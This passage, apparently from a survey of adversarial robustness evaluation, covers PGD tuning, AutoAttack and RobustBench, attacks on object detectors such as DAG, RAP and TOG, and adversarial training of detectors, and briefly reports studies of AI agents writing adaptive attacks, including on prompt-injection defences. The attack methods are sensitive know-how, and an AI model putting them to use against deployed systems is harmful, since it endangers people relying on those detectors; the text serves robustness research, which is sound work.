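### Logit pairing and the attacker's settings

PGD can also fail when the gradients are usable but the attacker's settings are poor. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a defence of the same name (ALP), which penalises a network during training when its logits, the raw class scores it later converts to probabilities, differ between a clean image and its adversarial version. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a targeted PGD attack with ε = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues.

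Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, first reran the released evaluation code with 100 steps instead of the default 20, which lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps or until it converged. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network classified 98.6% of the attacked images as a randomly chosen target class. The loss surface near the images was bumpier than an ordinary network's, so the attack needed more steps. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from unreleased models, so the 27.9% and the 0.6% were measured on different networks.

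Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also tested two cheaper methods from the same paper, which need no adversarial examples in training. Clean logit pairing (CLP) pushes the logits of different clean images together, and logit squeezing (LSQ) penalises large logits. Mosbach and colleagues searched over step sizes and numbers of steps, then added random restarts. They also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at nearby points instead of computing it through the network. The accuracies on 1,000 MNIST images, with a budget of 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, were:

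| Training | SPSA | PGD, 40 steps of 2.55 | PGD, 200 steps of 50 | The same with 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 44.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| LSQ | 54.1% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| ALP | 94.4% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| PGD adversarial training | 92.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The 40-step attack, the default for MNIST, overstated the accuracy of the LSQ network by at least 65 points. Using more and longer steps removed about half of that, and restarts removed the rest. The full attack needs up to two million gradient computations per image, far more than most evaluators would think to run. The same effort lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained network by only seven points. SPSA was weaker than the tuned PGD attack but beat default PGD by 16 points on the LSQ network, one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues had described.

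ALP did better on MNIST than related methods that need less computation, and on CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for one form of adversarial training. But on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a released ALP model fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether ALP's small advantages came from real robustness or only from a more distorted loss surface.

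### A step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed such failures on two of PGD's defaults, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, except when the step size is very small, which didn't give better results. They concluded that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

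Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball, and reduces it when progress stalls. It checks progress at fixed points in the run. With 100 iterations, these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search explores for a long time before it starts to refine. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

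- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

After the step size is halved, the search resumes from the best point it has found. Each update also includes part of the previous one, a technique called momentum.

The toy loss from the first section shows why this helps. With α = 1, PGD alternated between (0, 0) and (1, 1) forever. Only half of its steps raised the loss, so the 75% rule would halve the step size to 0.5 and return the search to (0, 0), the better of the two points. Without momentum, the search then reaches the true maximum at (1, −1) in four steps, passing through (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5).

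### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the true class. Its gradient shrinks as p approaches 1. Suppose the logits for three classes are 10, 7 and 4, and the first class is correct. Then p is 0.95, and the attack has a usable gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 in the network's last layer doesn't change any image's predicted class, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But p is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds 1 − p to zero, and the gradient becomes zero.

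Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, the maximum is over all other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, DLR is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change it. DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

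Croce and Hein compared the two changes on 43 models at the same number of iterations. The best fixed-step version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Replacing only the step rule with APGD lowered this to 54.00%, replacing only the loss with DLR lowered it to 50.47%, and replacing both lowered it to 48.53%. On average, the loss mattered more than the step size. A fixed step did better than APGD on some models, and on most of these the defence masked its gradients and the best step size was the extreme value of 2ε.

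### Four attacks in one suite

AutoAttack combines four attacks: APGD on the cross-entropy loss, APGD on a targeted version of DLR, FAB, and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. The three gradient attacks take 100 iterations per run, and the targeted ones aim in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are the same for every model, so evaluators don't need to tune them.

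Four CIFAR-10 models, attacked with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, show why Croce and Hein wanted a mixture of attacks. The "reported" column gives the robust accuracy published in each defence's own paper.

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
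| Neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Modified training loss | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

A well-tuned 100-step attack on the cross-entropy loss would have measured almost 90% robust accuracy for the model with the modified training loss, when it was actually zero. On the k-winners-take-all model, the attack without gradients worked best. By contrast, all three gradient attacks gave similar results on the PGD-trained network.

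AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the published figure for 48 of 49 deterministic models. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the 49th model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which was obtained using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

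### Tailored attacks or a fixed suite

Athalye and colleagues also wanted every defence to face an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Researchers took up the advice, and by 2020 nearly all new defences came with an attack described as adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen defences they selected from recent major conferences.

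Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Researchers also often chose a loss that could be maximised without causing a misclassification, a fault that more steps can't correct. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

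The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs survive and make the prediction jump. AutoAttack had already reduced its accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.50%. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and the accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack had therefore still overstated the model's robustness by at least 11 percentage points.

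Relying on adaptive attacks makes defences hard to compare. Each attack takes time and fits one defence, so a high score may mean only that nobody has tried hard to break the defence. Croce and colleagues note that an earlier website, RobustML, relied entirely on outside researchers to submit evaluations and received too few. A fixed suite of attacks gives every model the same test, but it works reliably only on some kinds of model. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation loop on each image. These exclusions closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient that Athalye and colleagues found.

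RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry, flags a model if Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, and invites anyone to submit adaptive attacks. The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. On the current CIFAR-10 list, whose newest entries date from 2024, the two differ by more than one point for only four of 99 models. This is good evidence that AutoAttack is reliable, although few models may have faced a serious adaptive attack.

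The gaps can still change the ranking. MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. APGD combined with BPDA lowers it to 73.10%, below the leader's 73.71%. On the CIFAR-100 list, its score drops from 44.78% under AutoAttack to 42.25%, and it loses first place there too. A network based on differential equations falls further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when the attacker adds adversarial images generated on the ordinary network it was built from.

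Another criticism is that AutoAttack is too harsh a test. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple algorithms can identify nearly all of AutoAttack's images as adversarial at ε = 8/255, so such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is relevant to predicting real attacks, but it doesn't establish worst-case robustness, because an attacker who knows about the screening can try to evade it. Tramèr and colleagues got past many defences of this type by making an adversarial image's internal features match those of an ordinary image from another class.

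### Can AI agents write the attacks?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents based on large language models can write adaptive attacks. If they could, evaluators would be able to tailor attacks to each defence at scale. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research code, and 24 that teachers had rewritten as clear exercises for a self-study course. An agent has to produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images, and succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below half of its original value. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real implementations, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%.

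In a preprint of the same work, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report where the agents got stuck. Each agent had to run the defended model, make it differentiable, carry out a one-step FGSM attack as a quick check that the gradient pointed in a useful direction, and then extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations, so most failures came before it had a gradient. In one case the agent wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which made the model technically differentiable but gave the attack no useful information. When FGSM worked and PGD did not, the cause was obfuscated gradients, and the agent never found the fix.

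These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer agents would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated adaptive attacks on ten defences against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack an AI agent. It found that fixed test sets often greatly overstated how well the defences worked, though some defences gave real protection. Neither study concerns image classifiers, but both are evidence that adaptive attacks can be automated.

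### Checks for a PGD test

AutoAttack doesn't carry over directly to object detectors, because its DLR loss assumes one correct class per image. The checks behind it do carry over, with mAP in place of accuracy:

1. Plot the loss against the number of steps, and add steps until the curve is flat. A flat curve may still be a plateau well below the maximum, so this check is not enough without the others.
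2. Try several step sizes, both small and large. Logit squeezing failed against larger steps, whereas RobustDet, a defended detector discussed later, failed against smaller ones.
3. Restart from several random points, and keep the most damaging result for each image.
4. Increase the budget until the score reaches zero. If some score remains even when ε covers the whole pixel range, the attack is at fault.
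5. Run an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack. If it finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the gradients or the settings need attention.

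## Building an attack from a detector's loss

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the image's one label is wrong, but ruining one of a detector's many boxes may barely change the mAP. To run PGD on a detector, an attacker has to choose which boxes to attack, what should happen to them, and where in the network to compute the loss. Three attacks from 2017 to 2020 differ in these choices.

### DAG: a wrong label for every proposal

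In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), Xie, Wang and colleagues treated detection by Faster R-CNN as many classification problems on the same image, one for each proposed region. Their attack, dense adversary generation (DAG), picks a wrong label for every proposed region on an object and changes the image until the network classifies none of them correctly.

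The wrong labels come from a random shuffle of the classes, separate for each image, in which no class keeps its place. If the shuffle turns "dog" into "train", then "train" is the wrong label for every proposal on a dog. DAG lowers this loss:

L = Σₙ [fₙ(true label) − fₙ(wrong label)]

Here fₙ(c) is the logit of class c for proposal n. Logits don't saturate as probabilities do, so a confident prediction still gives a usable gradient. In Croce and Hein's tests, the cross-entropy loss often failed to provide one for such predictions. The gradient at each step includes only the active proposals, those the network still labels correctly, so the attack concentrates on the proposals it has yet to flip.

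The harder problem was choosing which proposals to attack. The first stage computes its proposals from the image, so a perturbed image produces a new set, which the network may classify correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the IoU threshold for NMS in the first stage from its usual 0.70 to 0.90 during the attack. NMS then removed only near-duplicates, and the average number of proposals per image rose from about 300 to about 3,000. With so many proposals, most boxes that the network might propose for the perturbed image were within a few pixels of one that DAG had attacked. DAG kept only the proposals that overlapped a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and gave that object's class a confidence above 0.1. Denser proposals made the attack stronger but also increased the number of steps it needed.

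Each step moves the image by

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.5 · r / ‖r‖∞

where r is the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The pixel value with the largest gradient moves by 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the others move proportionally less. DAG stops when no active proposals remain or after 150 steps. On average it took 47 steps against a Faster R-CNN with the small ZFNet backbone and 41 against one with the larger VGG-16, and it failed to converge on fewer than 1% of images.

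On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, DAG reduced the ZFNet detector's mAP from 58.70 to 3.61 and the VGG-16 detector's from 69.14 to 5.92. Versions of the two detectors trained on more data had higher mAP on clean images (61.07 and 72.07) but lower mAP under attack (1.95 and 3.36). When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it, no detector lost more than half a point of mAP, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern rather than its size.

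DAG resembles PGD in taking many small gradient steps, but it has no ε. The only limit on the perturbation is clipping to the valid pixel range of 0 to 255. A pixel value could move by 75 in 150 steps, and an image that takes more steps to fool gets a larger perturbation. PGD measures how much an attacker can degrade detection within a fixed ε, whereas DAG keeps changing the image until the attack succeeds. The detector's mAP under DAG is therefore not an upper bound on its robustness at any ε chosen in advance. To turn DAG into PGD, an evaluator would replace the scaled gradient with its sign and project the image back into the ε-ball after each step.

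### RAP: breaking the proposals themselves

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked the first stage instead. If the region proposal network (RPN) suggests no useful regions, the second stage has nothing to classify. For each proposal, the RPN gives a score s for whether the region contains any object, along with four offsets that adjust the position and size of the box. The attack, RAP, lowers the sum of two losses:

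- label loss = Σⱼ zⱼ log sⱼ
- shape loss = Σⱼ zⱼ [(Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)²]

The indicator zⱼ is 1 if the proposal overlaps a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and has a score above 0.4, and 0 otherwise. The label loss pushes down the scores of proposals with zⱼ = 1. The shape loss pulls their offsets towards τ, which Li and colleagues set to 100,000, far beyond any sensible correction.

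Raising the detector's own box loss instead would give the attack a poor starting direction. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so it is zero for a box that fits perfectly. A one-step attack would get no gradient from such a box, and an iterative attack could use the box loss only after another term had moved the box. RAP's distant target gives a strong gradient from the first step.

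That gradient may even be too strong. With τ at 100,000, the slope of the shape loss is about 200,000 for each offset, while the slope of the label loss with respect to the RPN's raw score never exceeds 0.6. The published formula adds the two losses without weights, so the shape loss should determine the direction of nearly every step.

RAP limits the perturbation by stopping if the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher for smaller changes, falls below 30 decibels. This threshold corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Because the limit applies to an average, individual pixels can change much more than a PGD budget of ε = 8 would allow. RAP also stops after 210 steps, or earlier if no proposal still meets the two conditions. In the experiments, every run took all 210 steps without reaching the PSNR limit.

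On 3,000 COCO images, RAP reduced the AP50 of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 59.2 to 5.1, while random noise left it at 58.7. With the much deeper ResNet-152 backbone, AP50 fell from 64.8 to 17.3.

### TOG: four loss terms and several outcomes

DAG and RAP both need an RPN, so neither can directly attack a one-stage detector. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, built their attack, whose name stands for targeted adversarial objectness gradient, from the loss that the detector minimises during training. Their formulas follow YOLOv3, a one-stage detector that outputs 10,647 candidate boxes for each image. Its training makes one candidate responsible for each true object. Let mᵢ be 1 if candidate i is responsible for an object and 0 if not, and let Cᵢ be its objectness. The loss has four terms:

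- objectness: −Σᵢ mᵢ log Cᵢ
- no-object: −Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) log(1 − Cᵢ)
- location: Σᵢ mᵢ [(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (√wᵢ − √ŵᵢ)² + (√hᵢ − √ĥᵢ)²]
- class: −Σᵢ mᵢ Σ_c [pᵢ(c) log p̂ᵢ(c) + (1 − pᵢ(c)) log(1 − p̂ᵢ(c))]

Symbols with a hat are predictions, and those without are the correct values. The objectness term is small when the responsible candidates have objectness near 1, and the no-object term is small when all the others have objectness near 0. The location term compares box centres, widths and heights. Its square roots make a ten-pixel error count for more on a small box. Predicting a width of 30 instead of 20 adds 1.0 to the loss, but predicting 210 instead of 200 adds only 0.12. The class term compares the predicted probability of each class with the correct value, which is 1 for the object's class and 0 for the rest. Training minimises a weighted sum of the four terms.

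TOG repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ, T)))

where T is the target set, the list of objects that the loss treats as correct. The minus sign lowers the loss, and a plus sign would raise it. TOG starts from the clean image, so in strict terms it is BIM. The choice of target set and sign determines the outcome:

| Outcome | Target set | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Empty | Lower |
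| Fabrication | The detector's output on the clean image | Raise |
| Mislabelling | The same output with wrong labels | Lower |
| Untargeted | The true objects | Raise |

With an empty target set, every mᵢ is 0, so only the no-object term remains. Lowering this term pushes all 10,647 objectness values towards 0, and the detector outputs no detections. In a mislabelling attack, the loss is lowest when the detector keeps its original boxes but gives them the wrong labels.

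Fabrication in its original form raises the full loss, which increases the objectness of background boxes but also uses part of the perturbation to damage the real detections. A second paper by Chow, Liu and colleagues, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), used an empty target set and raised only the objectness loss, which pushes every candidate towards being an object. On SSD512, a version of the one-stage detector SSD, the mAP after fabrication fell from 8.34 in the first paper to 0.50 in the second. The new target set may not explain the whole drop, because the mAP after the vanishing attack on the same detector also fell, from 9.90 to 6.23.

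The first paper used ε = 0.031 and α = 0.008 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 and 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, and took ten steps. A pixel value can reach the edge of its interval in four steps, which leaves six for corrections. These are the resulting mAP values:

| Detector | Test set | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, most likely class | Mislabelling, least likely class |
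|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 backbone | VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone | VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 |
| SSD300 | VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
| SSD512 | VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 backbone | COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 |

The "most likely" attack targets the wrong class to which the detector assigns the highest probability, and the "least likely" attack targets the one with the lowest. The "least likely" attack did more damage on every detector, although it often failed to produce the target label. In the second paper, fewer than 80% of objects received the target label, but nearly all received some wrong label.

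No entry in the table is above 10, but the attacks cause very different failures. A vanishing attack makes the detector find nothing, a fabrication attack makes it report objects everywhere, and a mislabelling attack leaves its boxes in the right places but with the wrong classes. To separate these cases, Winter and colleagues report average precision with all classes merged into one, so that a detected dog counts as correct even if it is mislabelled, but a missed dog does not.

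An attacker can also use TOG to train a single perturbation to add to every image. Chow and colleagues trained one on 12,800 images, and it reduced mAP to 14.16 for the first YOLOv3 model and to 46.17 for SSD512. This perturbation does less damage than one made for each image, but an attacker can apply it in about a millisecond.

### Comparing attacks that have different limits

In their second paper, Chow and colleagues ran DAG, RAP and untargeted TOG on the same Faster R-CNN, which had a clean mAP of 67.37 on VOC. The two older attacks, DAG and RAP, each needed more than 30 steps, compared with ten for TOG.

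| Attack | mAP | Largest change to a pixel value (0 to 255) | Share of pixels changed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 2.64 | 8 | 98% | 1.7 s |
| DAG | 3.56 | 6 | 49% | 8.0 s |
| RAP | 4.78 | 21 | 53% | 4.0 s |

TOG left the lowest mAP and took the least time, but its perturbations were the largest by Euclidean distance, which combines the changes to all pixels. They were 29 times as large as DAG's. Like other sign-based attacks, TOG uses most of its perturbation budget even where a smaller change would be enough. DAG came within a point of TOG's mAP with perturbations that were smaller by both measures. The table therefore doesn't show which attack is strongest for a given perturbation size. An evaluator would have to run all three losses inside the same ε-ball to find out.

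Attacks that use an ε may apply it differently. Winter and colleagues found that one recent attack, EBAD, uses ε to limit the change in the finished image, while another, CAA, uses it to limit the change at each step. A third, OSFD, produced changes as large as 7 when its ε was 5. Measuring the largest change in the finished images is safer than relying on the setting.

### Two boxes and two losses

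An attacker who wants a detector to miss objects can raise the ordinary loss or push objectness towards zero. These two methods act on different boxes.

Suppose an image contains two objects, and the boxes responsible for them have objectness 0.9 and 0.3. The network computes each objectness C from a raw score u with the sigmoid function, C = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), so the attack has to lower u. The ordinary objectness loss is −log C, and its slope with respect to u has size 1 − C. The vanishing loss is −log(1 − C), and its slope has size C. These slopes are the weights with which each box contributes to the gradient:

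| Attack | Weight of the box at 0.9 | Weight of the box at 0.3 | As a box is suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the ordinary loss | 0.1 | 0.7 | Its weight rises towards 1 |
| Push objectness to zero | 0.9 | 0.3 | Its weight falls towards 0 |

If increasing a pixel's value lowers one box's raw score and raises the other's by the same amount, the attack moves the pixel in the direction that lowers the score of the box with the larger weight. An attack on the ordinary loss lowers the weak box's score and makes the confident box more confident. The vanishing attack lowers the confident box's score and raises the weak one's. In the full loss, the gradients of the class and box terms can also have opposite signs at a pixel, and the larger one then sets the direction.

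The imbalance grows as the attack proceeds. Suppose the detector outputs only boxes with objectness above 0.25, and the attack has already lowered the weaker box to 0.1. The ordinary loss now gives that box a weight of 0.9, although it no longer appears in the output. Lowering its objectness from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 4.6 to the loss without changing the output. Lowering the confident box from 0.9 to 0.2 would remove the last detection but add only 1.5. One attack can therefore reach a higher loss than another and still leave more objects detected.

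RAP's label loss has the same slope as the ordinary loss, but RAP excludes a proposal once its score falls below 0.4, which limits the effort wasted on it. DAG drops a proposal as soon as the network misclassifies it. The vanishing loss needs no cut-off because a box automatically loses its weight when it is suppressed.

The second paper by Chow and colleagues gives results for both kinds of loss at the same budget, so they can serve as a test of this argument:

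| Detector | Clean mAP | Raise the ordinary loss | Push objectness to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 |
| YOLOv3 with Darknet-53, VOC | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| YOLOv3 with Darknet-53, COCO | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 |
| YOLOv3 with MobileNet, VOC | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| SSD300, VOC | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 |

The vanishing loss did better on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, as expected from the example, but clearly worse on both SSD models. SSD has no separate objectness score and treats background as one more class, so the example doesn't apply to it directly. The example also leaves out an advantage of the ordinary loss, which can lower mAP by creating false boxes and wrong labels as well as by hiding objects.

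The better loss can also depend on the number of steps. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, rewrote TOG for different software and ran it with ε = 10/255 on a Faster R-CNN that scored 58.1 on clean COCO images. With one step, the vanishing attack reduced the score to 44.8, compared with 48.3 for the untargeted attack. With ten steps, the untargeted attack was stronger, reducing the score to 25.8, compared with 40.2 for the vanishing attack. The order reversed in the same way on their YOLOv3, although both attacks were much weaker there than Chow and colleagues had found. On the Faster R-CNN, the nine extra steps lowered the score by less than five points with the vanishing loss and by more than 22 with the untargeted loss, so an evaluator who tried only the vanishing loss would have underestimated how much extra steps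 can strengthen an attack.

### True labels or the detector's own output

The loss requires a list of correct objects, which the attacker can take from the human annotations or from the detector's output on the clean image. For classifiers, Kurakin and colleagues recommended using the predicted label to avoid label leaking. For detectors, the choice also affects which boxes the attack targets, because a detector usually misses some objects and reports some false ones even on a clean image.

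Suppose the detector misses a dog, giving it an objectness of 0.02, and reports a false box on a patch of grass. An untargeted attack with the true labels gives the dog a weight of 0.98, even though the detector never found it. An attack that uses the detector's own output leaves out the dog and tries to suppress the false box as if it were a real object, which would raise the detector's precision if it succeeded. Neither reference is ideal. An evaluator who has the annotations could instead use only the true objects that the detector finds on the clean image. An attacker in the field usually has no annotations and must rely on the detector's output.

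Phuc, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, update the reference as the attack proceeds. They run the detector again at every step and multiply the loss gradient by a mask that covers the boxes it currently predicts. The attack stops changing an object's pixels when the object disappears from the output, and resumes if it returns. The mask is the sum of all the boxes, so a pixel in two boxes changes twice as much as it would in one. The attack ends when the detector reports no boxes or when the distortion reaches a chosen limit. The mask reduces distortion, but it also prevents changes to the background, which can affect a detection too.

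### NMS and box matching

A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't affect which boxes survive NMS, and occasionally swaps one box for another, so NMS has no useful derivative. Attacks therefore compute the loss on the candidates before NMS, as training does. The attack must then change every candidate on an object. If it suppresses only the highest-scoring box on a dog, NMS no longer deletes the second-highest, and the detector still reports the dog.

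Faster R-CNN also applies NMS in the middle of the network, between the proposals and the final classifier. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) ran the first stage at every step and treated the proposals that remained after NMS as constants when they computed the gradient of the second stage. This gradient doesn't account for how a change to the image would move the proposals, but Chen and colleagues found the approximation good enough. Repeated steps help because each one recomputes the proposals. A one-step attack of this kind relies entirely on the proposals from the clean image.

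Daedalus, the attack that shrinks boxes until they no longer overlap, defeats NMS without differentiating it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, considered lowering the IoU of every pair of boxes directly, but 10,647 candidates form nearly 57 million pairs. Their cheaper loss averages two terms over the candidates of the attacked classes:

(cᵢ − 1)² + (wᵢhᵢ / WH)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence of box i, wᵢ and hᵢ are its width and height, and W and H are the image's width and height. Lowering the first term makes the detector confident in every box, and lowering the second shrinks the boxes. Wang and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of up to 99.9% and an mAP of zero. The loss would work inside PGD, although they used a different method that minimises both the loss and the size of the perturbation.

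Computing a training loss also requires matching predictions to true objects. YOLOv3 matches them using the true box's position and its overlap with fixed reference shapes called anchors, so the match doesn't change while an attack alters the image. DETR uses Hungarian matching, which finds the pairing of predictions and objects with the lowest total mismatch. Because the mismatch depends on the predictions, the pairing can change at every step of the attack.

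This can make an attack's steps undo each other. Suppose two DETR predictions cover the same dog equally well, with dog scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The matching assigns the dog to the first prediction and "no object" to the second. An attack that raises the ordinary loss lowers the first score but raises the second, because the loss treats a high dog score as an error when the target is "no object". If the scores become 0.5 and 0.7, the matching switches, and the next step pushes both scores back. The detector reports a dog throughout. Smaller steps don't remove the conflict, but a vanishing loss does, because its target set is empty and there is nothing to match. The conflict may explain some weak results on transformer detectors. Researchers have since designed attacks specifically for these detectors, such as AFOG.

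### PGD inside a patch

The attacks so far may change the whole image. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only a small part of it, and a mask adapts PGD to this case:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · M · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. Patch attacks usually allow any colour, so each pixel value in the patch can range from 0 to 255, while the rest of the image stays fixed. The projection still clips pixel values to their allowed range. A patch can also affect boxes it doesn't touch, because the detector's features combine information from a wide area.

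The mask can have any shape. Chen and colleagues changed only the red area of a stop sign, so that people could still read the white letters. They also varied the sign's size, angle and background during the optimisation, and penalised large changes instead of capping them at ε. When they printed one of the signs and photographed it indoors from several distances and angles, Faster R-CNN labelled it as a person 87% of the time.

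A patch attack changes far fewer pixels than a whole-image attack, but it can change each of them much more. With a step size of α = 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, ten steps can change a pixel by up to 20, which is more than twice a whole-image budget of ε = 8 but less than a tenth of a patch pixel's range. Crossing the full range takes 128 steps. DPatch, an attack that places a small square in the image, originally used between 1,000 and 20,000 steps. When Nguyen and colleagues limited it to ten, it reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN by only 6%. DPAttack, which spreads its changes over thin grid-like patterns on the objects, reduced the mAP by 20% with ten steps and by 19% with one.

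## Detectors trained on one-step attacks and tested with twenty steps

Adversarial training attacks every training image in every epoch (one pass through the data), so using a one-step attack instead of a many-step one would save most of the computation. One-step attacks measure robustness poorly, but training on them might still produce a robust model, and a many-step attack could then test whether it did. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues failed that test completely, but detectors trained in a similar way have done better.

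### Class gradients and box gradients

Zhang and Wang's *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) trained SSD and several other one-stage detectors on one-step adversarial images. These detectors learn from the sum of a class loss and a box loss, which both depend on the same backbone, so an attack on either loss harms both tasks. They found that one step of ε = 8 to raise the class loss of an ordinary SSD also made the predicted boxes fit the true objects less well, and that a step that raised the box loss also reduced classification accuracy.

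Still, when Zhang and Wang plotted the two gradients against each other, they found that the values covered different ranges and the directions were often inconsistent. They also ran attacks with the class loss and with the box loss from many random points around one image. The resulting images formed two groups, one for each loss, that only partly overlapped.

Suppose the class loss has gradients of 3 and 1 with respect to two pixel values, and the box loss has gradients of −2 and −4. The gradients of the total loss are then 1 and −3, so FGSM raises the first value and lowers the second. If the losses are linear, changing each value by one unit this way adds 2 to each loss. An attack on the class loss alone would have added 4 to it, and an attack on the box loss alone would have added 6. The combined attack therefore damages each task less than an attack aimed at that task would.

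Zhang and Wang's training method therefore keeps the two attacks apart. It processes each training image as follows:

1. Move the image to a random point x̃ in the ε-ball.
2. From that point, take one full-budget step along each loss: x_cls = Π(x̃ + ε · sign(∇L_cls(x̃))) and x_box = Π(x̃ + ε · sign(∇L_box(x̃))).
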